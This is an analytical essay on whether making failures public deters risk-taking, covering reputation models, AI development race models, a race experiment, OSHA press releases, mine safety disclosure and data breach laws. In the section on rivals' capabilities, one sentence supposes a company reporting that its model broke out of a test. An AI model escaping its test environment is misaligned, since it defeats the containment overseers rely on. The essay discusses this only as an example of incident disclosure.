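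The second result is that a reform that makes failures more visible can raise a firm's payoff from taking risks. Suppose a disclosure rule raises the visibility of failures, *v*₀, from 0.2 to 0.8. The firm fails 16 percent of the time and a recorded failure leaves it with a reputation of 0.5, so its payoff from the risky option rises by 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.048. In this example, the gain is 0.06 times the firm's initial reputation, so the most trusted firms gain most from the reform.

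### A prediction about security breaches

Lukyanov predicts that after a law requires companies to disclose security breaches, risky releases will increase more among high-reputation firms than among others. He also expects a smaller share of risky releases to succeed, because firms will go ahead on weaker signs of success. He suggests measuring risk by how fast firms ship software, or by how many of their releases contain major new features, and comparing sectors before and after a law takes effect.

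The prediction is untested. The paper is theoretical, and the charts and the table of signs in its appendix are templates for a future study.

Lukyanov divides the visibility of failures into a share *k* that the law forces into the open and a chance *δ* that somebody discovers one of the rest:

*v*₀ = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *δ*

With *k* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.5, 60 percent of failures become public. If a new law raises *k* to 0.5, 75 percent do. Lukyanov recognises that firms may respond by monitoring their systems less, but he argues that visibility will still rise. It will rise only if the cut in monitoring is modest. If less monitoring lowers *δ* to 0.1, just 55 percent of failures become public, fewer than before the law. Firms also can't report breaches they never noticed, even when the law requires it, so less monitoring should reduce *k* as well.

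Under his formula, fines and lawsuits weaken his case because they make a published failure more expensive, although he writes that they would strengthen it. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.5 for each published failure would turn the firm's gain from greater visibility into a loss.

### When a hidden failure leaves a reputation intact

The larger problem is that the formula leaves out the difference between failures that enter the record, which are worth *W*(*r*₀), and those that don't, which are worth nothing. In the example, publicity helps a firm that fails, because the firm falls from 0.8 to 0.5 if it publishes the failure and to zero if it hides it.

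The assumption is somewhat plausible for scientists, who get little credit for a study that nobody can read. It also makes sense if "not recorded" means the expert lost her job, another reading Lukyanov allows. But a company that hides a breach usually keeps its customers. The French chemical plant whose managers didn't tell inspectors about two runaway reactions had a reputation for openness with those inspectors.

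Suppose instead that a firm keeps its old reputation when it hides a failure. Raising *v*₀ from 0.2 to 0.8 then leaves it with a reputation of 0.5 instead of 0.8 in 60 percent of failures. Its payoff from the risky option changes by 0.16 × 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.8), a fall of about 0.029, so the same reform now has the opposite effect.

If successes are always visible, the two versions compare as follows. A safe choice pays 0.8 throughout.

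| Share of failures that become public | Risky option, hidden failures worth nothing | Risky option, hidden failures cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.736 | 0.838 |
| 80 percent | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| 100 percent | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When every failure is visible, the assumption no longer matters. With less visibility, a firm in Lukyanov's version is too timid, because any failure might go unseen and the firm would then lose its whole reputation. In the other version the firm is too bold, because it gets credit for its successes while some of its failures stay hidden. Greater visibility corrects both errors, so the firm takes more risk in Lukyanov's version and less in the other.

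The second version usually describes security breaches and industrial accidents better. It also matches the basic deterrence condition, in which a firm bears the loss from an incident only if the incident becomes public.

Lukyanov's proposed test may not distinguish the two. The table below shows how the same reform changes the payoff from risk for firms with different reputations.

| Reputation before the choice | Hidden failures worth nothing | Hidden failures cost nothing |
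|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.036 | −0.043 |
| 0.80 | +0.048 | −0.029 |
| 0.95 | +0.057 | −0.009 |

In both columns, the figures rise with reputation. A study therefore could not confirm Lukyanov's theory just by finding that risky releases had increased among trusted firms relative to less trusted ones. The same pattern would appear if every firm had become more careful and the most trusted had changed least, because one failure does little damage to a reputation of 0.95. Researchers would have to check whether risky releases rose or fell overall.

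### What people conclude from silence

Both versions assume that an audience learns nothing from the absence of news. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that people can also form beliefs about companies from what the companies don't say or visibly do. A firm with no reported breaches looks good if a law requires firms to report nearly all of them, but its clean record means little if firms can easily hide breaches.

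If success is the absence of a breach, the audience hears nothing whether the risky option succeeds or the firm hides a failure. An audience that knows what share of failures become public, and reasons correctly, will give a silent firm a reputation of 0.81 if one failure in five becomes public and 0.84 if four in five do. Averaged over silence and published failures, the firm's reputation after taking the risk is exactly 0.8 in both cases. Visibility therefore has no effect on a firm that knows no more about its own competence than the audience does.

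Making failures more visible does affect firms that know whether they are competent. If a firm knows that it is incompetent, its expected reputation after taking the risky option falls from 0.785 to 0.734. If it knows that it is competent, its expected reputation rises from 0.804 to 0.817, because a clean record is more convincing when failures are more visible. Disclosure might therefore discourage incompetent firms from taking risks while encouraging competent ones, which would be better than making all firms equally timid. The calculation assumes that people draw no conclusions from the firm's decision to take the risk.

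Actual audiences probably fall somewhere between one that reads a lot into silence and one that ignores it. Most customers don't know what share of breaches a company has to report. Even perfectly rational buyers may not infer much from silence, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing.

### Being found out in a race

How much risk a firm takes may also depend on its rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers to build a powerful AI system. Developers earn some revenue at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

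Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. In each round, people may also find out that they skipped the precautions, in which case nobody uses their product and they earn nothing for that round.

In the main example, the market is worth 4 units a round and precautions cost 1. Two safe developers split the market and earn 1 each after costs. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, so if nobody finds out, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6 after costs. If people do find out, the safe developer gets the whole market for that round.

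Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe conduct tends to spread if it earns more than unsafe conduct against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The average earnings per round below are for a long race with no risk of a setback, where the final prize is so distant that revenue matters more.

| Chance of being found out in a round | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
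|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 30 percent | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 60 percent | 1.52 | 1.12 |

Safe and unsafe conduct do equally well when the chance of exposure is about 49 percent, and safe conduct does better above that. If unsafe developers also face a 40 percent risk of a setback, the cutoff falls to about 25 percent. Publicity can therefore help deter unsafe conduct when that conduct already carries some danger for the developer.

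In short races, however, monitoring makes almost no difference. Han and colleagues give an example with a prize of 10,000 and only 100 steps, so each step towards the prize is worth 100 units, compared with 4 units of revenue. A developer caught being unsafe loses its revenue for the round but stays in the race.

Against the same mix of opponents, an unsafe developer in this race has an expected payoff 4.5 times that of a safe one if it avoids a setback. It beats safe opponents outright, ties with unsafe ones, and reaches the prize sooner. Safe conduct has the higher expected payoff only if an unsafe developer's chance of avoiding a setback is below 1 in 4.5, or a setback risk above 78 percent.

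Han and colleagues also consider a longer-lasting punishment, in which a developer that is found out earns no revenue in any later round. In a long race, this works as well as certain detection. Even with a 1 percent chance of detection per round, a developer is found out after 100 rounds on average, and the long race has a million steps. In a short race, the punishment changes nothing, because the developer can still win the prize.

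Losing customers may therefore deter a firm that depends on its current sales, but not one that expects a huge reward for finishing first. To deter the second kind of firm, publicity would have to threaten that reward. If being found out disqualified a developer from the prize, even a 2.5 percent chance of detection per round would be enough to deter it in the short race. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish, and it would get through all of them undetected only 18 percent of the time. A licence suspension, or investors withdrawing the money for the next stage, could have this effect, but a week of bad press would not.

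Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring is better in some long races, because setbacks are unlikely and unsafe developers innovate faster. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, and even in the variant where a setback hurts others, it hurts only competing developers, so their conclusion doesn't apply to accidents that harm the public.

### Knowing how close a rival is

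In Han and colleagues' model, people find out how a developer behaves. Accident reports can also reveal how capable it is, which may make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to build the first powerful AI. The danger of a disaster can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it also grows when teams know more about each other.

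Suppose two teams each have a skill level that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each chooses a level of caution, also from 0 to 1, and the team with the higher skill minus caution wins. The winning team's AI is safe with a probability equal to that team's caution, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows anything about skill, including its own, both do best by choosing a caution of 0.5, which results in a 50 percent probability of disaster. More caution would make a team's victory safer but would reduce its chance of winning too much.

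If both teams learn both skill levels, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, so it does. The stronger team can then stay ahead only if its level of caution is no greater than its lead. With a lead of 0.6, the probability of disaster is 40 percent, and with a lead of 0.1, it is 90 percent. The average lead is one third, so the average probability of disaster rises to 67 percent.

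The leader becomes safer when it learns that its lead is large, and much more dangerous when it learns that its lead is small. The worrying incident reports are therefore those that show a competitor is closer than expected. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face could have made a rival more dangerous if that rival had thought it was well ahead.

One response would be to publish which safeguards failed and what harm followed, but give details of the system's abilities only to a regulator. This is harder for some incidents, since a company that reports that its model broke out of a test can hardly avoid revealing that the model is capable of it. Withholding details would achieve little for products already on sale, because competitors can buy and test them. The case for withholding is strongest for systems that a company has not released.

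The example also leaves out what a team might learn about its rival's precautions. A leading team may feel able to slow down if it sees that its rival is careful, but may hurry if it sees that its rival is careless.

### An experiment on falling behind

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how people behave in a simulated race to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company.

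In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see their opponent's past choices, risk and progress.

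Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 90 percent or 60 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe, contrary to another of the researchers' predictions.

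The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A player needs to be only half a step ahead to win. Against an opponent who plays Safe in all nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice wins the prize, with a setback risk of 10 percent even in the 90 percent group. The temptation to be slightly less safe than the other player therefore hardly depends on the maximum risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, so these findings are more tentative than the results of testing a prediction. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. In the fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time did so about 65 percent of the time if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

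Some of this may only reflect differences between pairs, since two players who were both reckless from the start will look as if they are copying each other. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for such differences, the figure falls to about 57 percent and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step behind had about a 57 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, compared with 50 percent for a player in an average position. This result is only just significant, and it is not significant when the model leaves out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further behind were less likely to choose it again. Falling behind seems to have mattered in some situations, but the data don't show that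 it drove unsafe play in general.

If competitors do copy each other's violations, publicity could spread them, as Carnegie and Carson argue it can among states. But these players faced no penalty for being seen, whereas an unsafe developer in Han and colleagues' model loses a round's revenue when people find out. Players in every pair could also see all of each other's choices, so there was no comparison group whose choices were hidden. To find out whether visibility itself makes people more or less careful, researchers would need to hide opponents' choices from some pairs, and penalise players in others when their Unsafe choices were revealed.

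## Press releases about workplace safety violations

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines passed a set amount. Johnson measured how publicity about one workplace affects others by using employers with slightly smaller fines as a comparison group, which the race experiment lacked.

### The policy

OSHA can't visit most workplaces. In 2016 it and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections, which covered less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces that have to follow the rules. Fines are also low, partly because the law limits them. In the years Johnson studied, the average inspection led to about $4,600 in penalties.

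Before 2009, each of OSHA's ten regional offices decided when to issue a press release. The New England and Southeast offices issued one when penalties reached $40,000, one office in the Midwest did so at $100,000, and some issued almost none. In May 2009, headquarters set a cutoff of $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. Only about one inspection in a hundred led to penalties that large.

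The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Each release described the violations and penalties and implied that the employer had put its workers in danger. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a release suggesting that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The *Gainesville Times* ran the story the same day. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called the practice "regulation by shaming".

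### Comparing employers near the cutoff

If workplaces near an employer with a $41,000 penalty later become safer than workplaces near one with a $39,000 penalty, publicity is the most likely reason. The comparison would be unreliable if employers could keep their penalties just below the cutoff. But OSHA told only its own staff the cutoff, and inspectors calculated penalties using a set method based partly on the employer's size and the number of workers exposed to the hazard. Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties just below the cutoff, and employers on either side had similar inspection records and were about equally likely to have a union.

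Because OSHA never announced the policy, managers could learn about it only by seeing a release or hearing about one. Managers who worked nearby in the same industry were most likely to do so, so Johnson counted a workplace as a peer if it was within 5 kilometres of the employer named in the release and in the same broad sector, such as manufacturing or construction. He left out mines, which have their own regulator.

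Johnson then counted the violations that inspectors found at peers over the next three years. This count could mislead if a release changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, since accidents and complaints trigger many inspections. So he also looked at only the inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and in the 2017 version of the study, violations fell by almost the same amount. To measure injuries, he counted the inspections that OSHA opened because a worker had died or at least three had been hospitalized.

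### The size of the effect

In the *Online Appendix* to the published 2020 version, Johnson estimates that inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at peers of employers just above the cutoff than at peers of those just below. But the regional offices followed the cutoff loosely, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations at peers by 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7 per inspection. That is a 73 percent reduction from the 2.3 that peers would otherwise have averaged.

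The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Johnson's standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or a fall of about a fifth at the low end. The estimated fall is smaller over larger areas, at 37 percent within 10 kilometres and 30 percent within 50. In other sectors, Johnson found no effect at any distance.

Two checks make it unlikely that something other than publicity caused the fall. When Johnson repeated the analysis with cutoffs at other amounts, the effect disappeared. He also looked at the years before 2009, when only the New England and Southeast offices used the $40,000 cutoff. Peers of employers just above that amount had fewer violations only in those two regions.

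The evidence on injuries is weaker, because serious accidents are rare. In the 2017 version, peers of employers just above the cutoff had 47 percent fewer serious accidents than peers of those just below. But crossing the cutoff led to an extra release only about a quarter of the time, so for releases to explain the whole gap, each one would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. Some of the gap is probably due to chance. The releases may well have prevented serious accidents, but the 47 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of their effect.

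### Why one release might equal 40 inspections or 210

In the published abstract, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. His 2017 estimate was "at least 40". The number rose mainly because he counted the benefits over a larger area.

The earlier estimate of 40 inspections covered peers within 5 kilometres, where OSHA made about 20 inspections in three years. Previous research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Johnson judged that a 73 percent fall was two to three times as large, and doubling 20 gave 40. This was slightly generous, since 73 is only about 1.5 times 48, which would give 30 inspections.

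Johnson told the magazine Safety+Health that he based the later estimate on the roughly 311 inspections within 50 kilometres. Violations there fell by about 30 percent, compared with 48 percent after an inspection. A release therefore reduced violations at each workplace by 0.625 times as much as an inspection would have, and 0.625 × 311 is about 194. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) put the ratio at 75 percent, which would give 233. The estimate can therefore be no more precise than "about 200".

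Both estimates leave out improvements at workplaces that OSHA didn't inspect, so they may be too low. They may also be too high, because they assume that an ordinary inspection affects only the workplace inspected. There is little evidence on whether OSHA inspections also deter violations at neighbouring workplaces, according to *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, although a few studies have found that environmental inspections do. In any case, OSHA can't replace inspections with press releases, because it has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds a violation.

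### Workers who can make an employer pay

Johnson thinks employers improved mainly because they feared how workers would respond to publicity. Workers often don't know how dangerous a job is when they take it. He cites a 1984 experiment in which workers told about hazards wanted higher pay and became more likely to quit. But a worker with little bargaining power can't do much with such information, so publicity should have more effect where unions are strong.

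To test this, Johnson compared counties by how often inspectors had found a union at the workplace, and compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. The figures below are for peers within 10 kilometres.

| Area | Average violations per inspection | Estimated change after a release |
|---|---|---|
| Counties with fewer unions | 2.18 | 0.00 |
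| Counties with more unions | 2.37 | −1.77 |
| Right-to-work states | 1.86 | +0.16 |
| Other states | 2.47 | −1.69 |

Johnson found that violations fell by roughly 70 percent where unions were strong, but he found no improvement where they were weak. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, though his standard errors don't quite rule it out. Employers in strongly unionised areas improved even if their own workers had no union, perhaps because they wanted to keep their workers from forming one.

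Strongly unionised areas also differ from others in ways that Johnson could not fully account for. Right-to-work states, for instance, tend to have other laws that favour employers. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of unions than the cutoff is about the effect of publicity.

Customers sometimes respond too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. The former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about a press release than a fine. But if the pressure had come mainly from customers, employers in weakly unionised areas should have improved as well.

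Workers are also the people these violations endanger, so they have a reason to act on the news and some power to do so. Residents downstream of a polluting factory have a reason to act too, but they lack that power, which may be why Brady and colleagues found almost no reputational penalty for environmental violations.

### Fear of the inspector

Managers may instead have improved safety because a press release reminded them that OSHA could fine them next. Johnson offers two pieces of evidence against this, but neither is strong.

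The publicised employers themselves seem to have improved. At later inspections, employers just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations than those just below, who had about 2.5. Both groups had just been through an inspection and paid similar fines, so the publicised employers could not have learned much about enforcement from a press release. But when Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference fell to 0.6, which could easily be due to chance.

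Johnson also reasoned that if managers used the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for, they would mainly fix the kinds of violation the releases described. In the 2017 version, other violations fell by more. In the published version, both kinds fell by 0.22 per inspection, but the violations described in the releases were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25 percent and the others by 15 percent. Managers may therefore have learned something about OSHA's priorities. They may also have expected more inspections of every kind, which this test can't detect.

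The union results don't settle the question either, because workers can punish an employer by calling the regulator. Managers in strongly unionised areas therefore have more reason to fear both their workers and an inspection.

### Tips to the regulator

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers call the regulator more often after a press release. They used freedom of information requests to obtain more than a million tips sent to OSHA. They studied 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023, comparing each county where OSHA publicised a violation with counties in the same state where a violation fell below the cutoff for a press release.

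After a press release, tips about employers in the same industry and county rose by about 15 percent. A typical county had 0.79 tips a month in the industry concerned, so the increase amounts to only about 0.7 extra tips per release over six months, or about 400 across all 554 releases.

The increase came mainly from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme and from those that a newspaper covered. It was also concentrated in states with strong unions, where workers have less reason to fear retaliation, and in counties far from an OSHA office. Workers reported more problems like those in the release but not significantly more of other kinds, which suggests they had learned what counts as a violation.

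OSHA acted on the tips. Inspections rose by about 14 percent, and the resulting violations and penalties rose by 21 percent. A manager who expected more enforcement after a neighbour's bad publicity would therefore have been right. This makes the enforcement explanation more plausible than Johnson's own tests suggest.

This increase is compatible with Johnson's finding that violations fell. He counted violations per inspection, while Heese and Leonelli counted all the violations inspectors found. Tips also lead inspectors to workplaces where somebody already knows of a problem, so the total can rise while most workplaces become safer.

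The extra tips can't fully explain Johnson's results, because they stopped after about six months, while the improvement he measured lasted the full three years. Managers may have kept fearing tips after the increase ended, or made lasting repairs in the first few months.

Heese and Leonelli also found fewer injuries in the two years after a release, and estimated the total reduction at 144. Their calculation requires a 48 percent fall in injuries to reach that number. The 0.48 percent given in a footnote is probably a misprint, since it would mean only one or two fewer injuries. Even if 48 percent is right, some of the reduction may have come from employers who improved before anybody reported them.

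### Publicity before an employer can respond

Employers object that OSHA publicises its accusations before anyone has tested them. After receiving a citation, an employer has 15 business days to comply, ask for a meeting or contest it before an independent commission. Newspapers have often reported the accusation by then.

In *The OSHA blaming and shaming game* (2017), the trade magazine ISHN asked safety specialists about OSHA's press releases. Mark Dreux, a lawyer for employers, said the facts in the releases were frequently wrong and OSHA would not correct them. An anonymous former OSHA official thought media attention worked better than fines, but agreed that the first release often gave a misleading picture of how bad conditions were. Neither said how many releases were wrong.

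Jim Frederick of the United Steelworkers union replied that the releases are factual statements about newsworthy events, and that other federal agencies publicise their cases the same way. In the large cases he had worked on, OSHA usually discussed the release with employers who were fixing the problem.

These replies don't help an employer whose citation OSHA later withdraws. Johnson's study doesn't either, because an unfounded accusation could frighten nearby employers as much as a true one. The former official suggested that OSHA issue corrections, which would answer much of the objection and still let workers learn about a hazard while it exists. If OSHA waited for a final judgment, some workers might be hurt or leave the job before they learned of the hazard.

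In September 2020, the deputy secretary of the Labor Department, which oversees OSHA, told agencies to issue press releases after a court judgment or settlement rather than after a citation, according to the labour law blog OnLabor (2020). The deputy secretary, Patrick Pizzella, wrote in a memo that a release could remain prominent in search results even if the case proved unjustified, Safety+Health reported. By then OSHA had begun publishing tables of employers with COVID-related citations, with little information about what each had done.

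### OSHA's practice in 2025 and 2026

OSHA's use of press releases has changed with the presidency. After Donald Trump first took office in January 2017, OSHA stopped announcing enforcement cases. When it resumed issuing releases, ENR, a construction magazine, found they were all about safety workshops and industry partnerships. Under President Biden, OSHA began publicising citations again.

The releases stopped again in January 2025. In *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, the journalist Todd Humber noted that OSHA had published nothing since 16 January, four days before Trump's second inauguration. This pause was shorter. OSHA's online list of news releases suggests that the agency was announcing citations again by April 2025 and had issued about 35 such releases by early April 2026, or two to three a month.

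OSHA has also resumed naming employers before they can contest a citation. On 15 July 2026, in *US Department of Labor cites big rig parts distributer for confined space*, the Labor Department announced proposed penalties of $264,380 against FleetPride, a truck parts company, after a worker suffocated while inspecting a tanker trailer. The release includes the company's 15-day deadline to respond and refers readers to OSHA's website for later changes to the case. That referral partly answers the complaint about corrections, although few newspaper readers are likely to check the website.

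Neither the list nor the release includes a penalty cutoff, so it is unclear whether OSHA still uses one. Many recent releases concern deaths or serious injuries, which suggests officials may now choose cases partly for their severity. If so, researchers could not measure the effect of the current releases as Johnson did, because the employers OSHA left out would differ too much from those it named.

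OSHA also has fewer cases to publicise. In the first nine months of Trump's second term, it brought 35 percent fewer cases than in the same period of previous administrations, and its penalties were 47 percent lower, at $94 million, according to an analysis by the policy research group Good Jobs First (cited in Insurance Journal, 2026). According to EHN's *Trump administration weakens OSHA penalties and inspections, raising risks for U.S. workers*, OSHA has also extended large penalty reductions to companies with no previous citations, including companies that have never been inspected. If OSHA still uses a dollar cutoff for press releases, these reductions will keep some employers out of the news who would once have been in it.

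## Mine safety, data breaches and what investors punish

OSHA's press releases reached workers and managers near the named employer. In 2010 the US Congress tried to reach investors by requiring mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports, although anyone could already look the records up online.

### Old records in a new place

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects US mines, had already been posting each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, but Rockefeller said that companies did not have to disclose their safety records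 publicly.

Rockefeller's provision, section 1503, applies to mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which are mostly companies with publicly traded shares. These owners must list serious citations, proposed fines, deaths and legal cases in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice within four business days of receiving an imminent-danger order. An inspector issues this order, which requires miners to leave the area, when a hazard could kill or seriously injure somebody before the company fixes it. When the SEC wrote its detailed rules, it acknowledged that companies already reported much of this information to federal regulators, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

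Companies normally have to report only *material* facts, those likely to affect an investor's decisions, but Section 1503 has no such threshold. In its 2014 annual report, Berkshire Hathaway, an insurance and industrial conglomerate, therefore listed 47 serious citations at one underground coal mine and a single one at a pit run by its brick company. Few investors would have found these records themselves. For example, a Berkshire subsidiary owned the power company PacifiCorp, which owned two thirds of the Bridger Coal Company, which owned one of Berkshire's Wyoming mines.

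### Fewer citations and injuries

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) tests whether repeating old information made mines safer. It compares how 2,726 mines covered by section 1503 and 23,533 other mines, most of them privately owned, changed between 2002 and 2013. Taking the difference between the two groups' changes removes the effect of anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment.

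Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by about 13 percent. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that kept miners off work for at least a week or permanently disabled or killed them, because miners whose pay depends on their safety record may not report minor ones. Covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. The estimated reduction was about 0.2 per 100, or one fewer injury a year for every 500 workers.

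Those figures come from a working paper. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), the published version, reports the same effects in its abstract but without percentages.

Inspectors could have caused some of the fall in citations by writing minor citations instead of serious ones, because they knew the serious ones would appear in financial reports. But minor citations, which companies don't have to report to investors, also fell at covered mines, and so did injuries, which don't depend on an inspector's leniency.

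Anger over Upper Big Branch may have frightened listed companies more than private ones, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Christensen and colleagues looked at the response to two accidents that killed 14 workers in West Virginia in January 2006. Newspaper coverage and internet searches rose sharply then too, and Congress passed a safety law that applied to all mines. Listed companies' mines did not respond differently from private companies' mines. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it comes from only one earlier episode, and listed companies may have attracted more of the blame in 2010.

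Christensen and colleagues found no increase in listed owners selling dangerous mines to private firms, which could also have improved the owners' records. Listed owners did become slightly more likely to close their most dangerous mines, which protects miners but doesn't make the remaining mines safer.

The improvement came with lower productivity. At coal mines, the only ones with suitable data, coal dug per hour of work fell by 7.1 percent relative to mines that section 1503 did not cover. Christensen and colleagues assumed a wage of $25 an hour, a coal price of $50 a ton and output of four tons an hour. Wages are then 12.5 percent of revenue, so the slower work costs about 0.9 percent of revenue. Their abstract and Chicago Booth's summary, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mistakenly give 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity itself, about an eighth of the actual estimate.

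The slower work is also evidence that safety improved. If companies had merely talked inspectors out of writing citations, their miners would have had no reason to dig less coal.

### How investors reacted

Before section 1503, imminent-danger orders appeared only on MSHA's website. Christensen and colleagues found no measurable change in the owners' share prices over the five trading days after 551 of these orders. Once companies also had to file a notice with the SEC, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five trading days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a $70 million loss in market value. By comparison, MSHA fined the entire industry a total of $152 million in 2011.

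Among companies that filed several notices, the first led to an average fall of 2.0 percent over two days, and later ones led to an average fall of 0.55 percent. This makes sense if investors learned from the first notice that the company had a dangerous mine and later notices only confirmed it.

These estimates are imprecise. The 0.7 percent average is significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. The gap between the median reactions before and after the law is 1.15 percentage points in the working paper but 1.4 in Chicago Booth's summary, so the estimate seems to have changed between drafts.

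An imminent-danger order stops work and may lead to fines, so it can reduce a company's profits, which matter to investors even if they don't care about miners. But orders had the same consequences before 2010, when share prices didn't react to them. Many investors were probably not looking at MSHA's website, which was only the 54,506th most visited in the United States in 2015.

Some investors seem to have cared about safety for its own sake. When a company filed a notice, funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible reduced their holdings by about 16 percent more than other mutual funds did. But such funds owned only about 0.3 percent of the average company's shares, so their extra sales amounted to about 0.05 percent of the company, too little to explain the fall in share prices.

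It is also not certain that share prices made mines safer. Of the 151 companies covered, 114 filed no imminent-danger notice between 2010 and 2014. They may have become more careful in order to avoid filing one. Section 1503 may instead have worked by informing the companies' own executives, a possibility that Christensen and colleagues mention but could not measure. Senior managers have to certify financial reports, so they now had to sign off on their mines' safety records every quarter. If that was the main reason for the improvement, a regulator might achieve much of it by making executives sign a confidential report.

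Either explanation means the simple model of deterrence needs correcting, because that model treats anything on the public record as fully visible. Mine citations were already public in 2009, but investors, journalists and executives became more likely to notice them in 2010. A regulator that adds incidents to a little-known database may therefore change very little, even if the database is complete and open to everyone.

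### Letters to people whose data was stolen

Data breach laws are meant to inform the victims. Starting with California in 2003, US states have required organisations to notify people whose personal information they lose. Thieves can use stolen names and account numbers to commit identity theft, borrowing or spending money as somebody else.

Such a law could reduce identity theft in two ways. It might deter carelessness, because companies would protect data better to avoid having to send the letters. Or people who receive a letter might watch their bank accounts and block new loans in their names, which would help them even if companies were as careless as before.

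In 2008, a draft study of these laws by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, based on US Federal Trade Commission data, found no statistically significant effect on identity theft, according to the conclusion quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* Their published paper, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), used data from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent, as the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) reports. The later data probably contributed to the change, since the June 2008 draft could not have included the last year and a half, but a result that appears only in the later version deserves some caution.

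In the published abstract, Romanosky and colleagues write that corporate breaches caused up to 35 percent of identity thefts with a known cause. Suppose the same share holds for thefts with no known cause, and the laws affected only thefts caused by breaches. If the 6.1 percent estimate is right, the laws must then have prevented at least 17 percent of those thefts. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because the FTC learns of identity theft when victims report it, and a letter about a breach may make a victim more likely to do so.

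Romanosky and colleagues expected data breach disclosure laws to reduce identity theft because notified consumers would protect themselves. A fall in identity theft is therefore poor evidence that companies became more careful. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, a Journalist's Resource commentary on the study, noted that nobody had yet tested whether these laws lead to tighter security.

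The study also can't test Lukyanov's prediction that trusted firms will release riskier products after such a law. Theft could fall because customers check their bank statements, even if companies release software faster and lose more data. Things outsiders can observe, such as how quickly companies install security updates on their web servers, would be better evidence of firms' behaviour.

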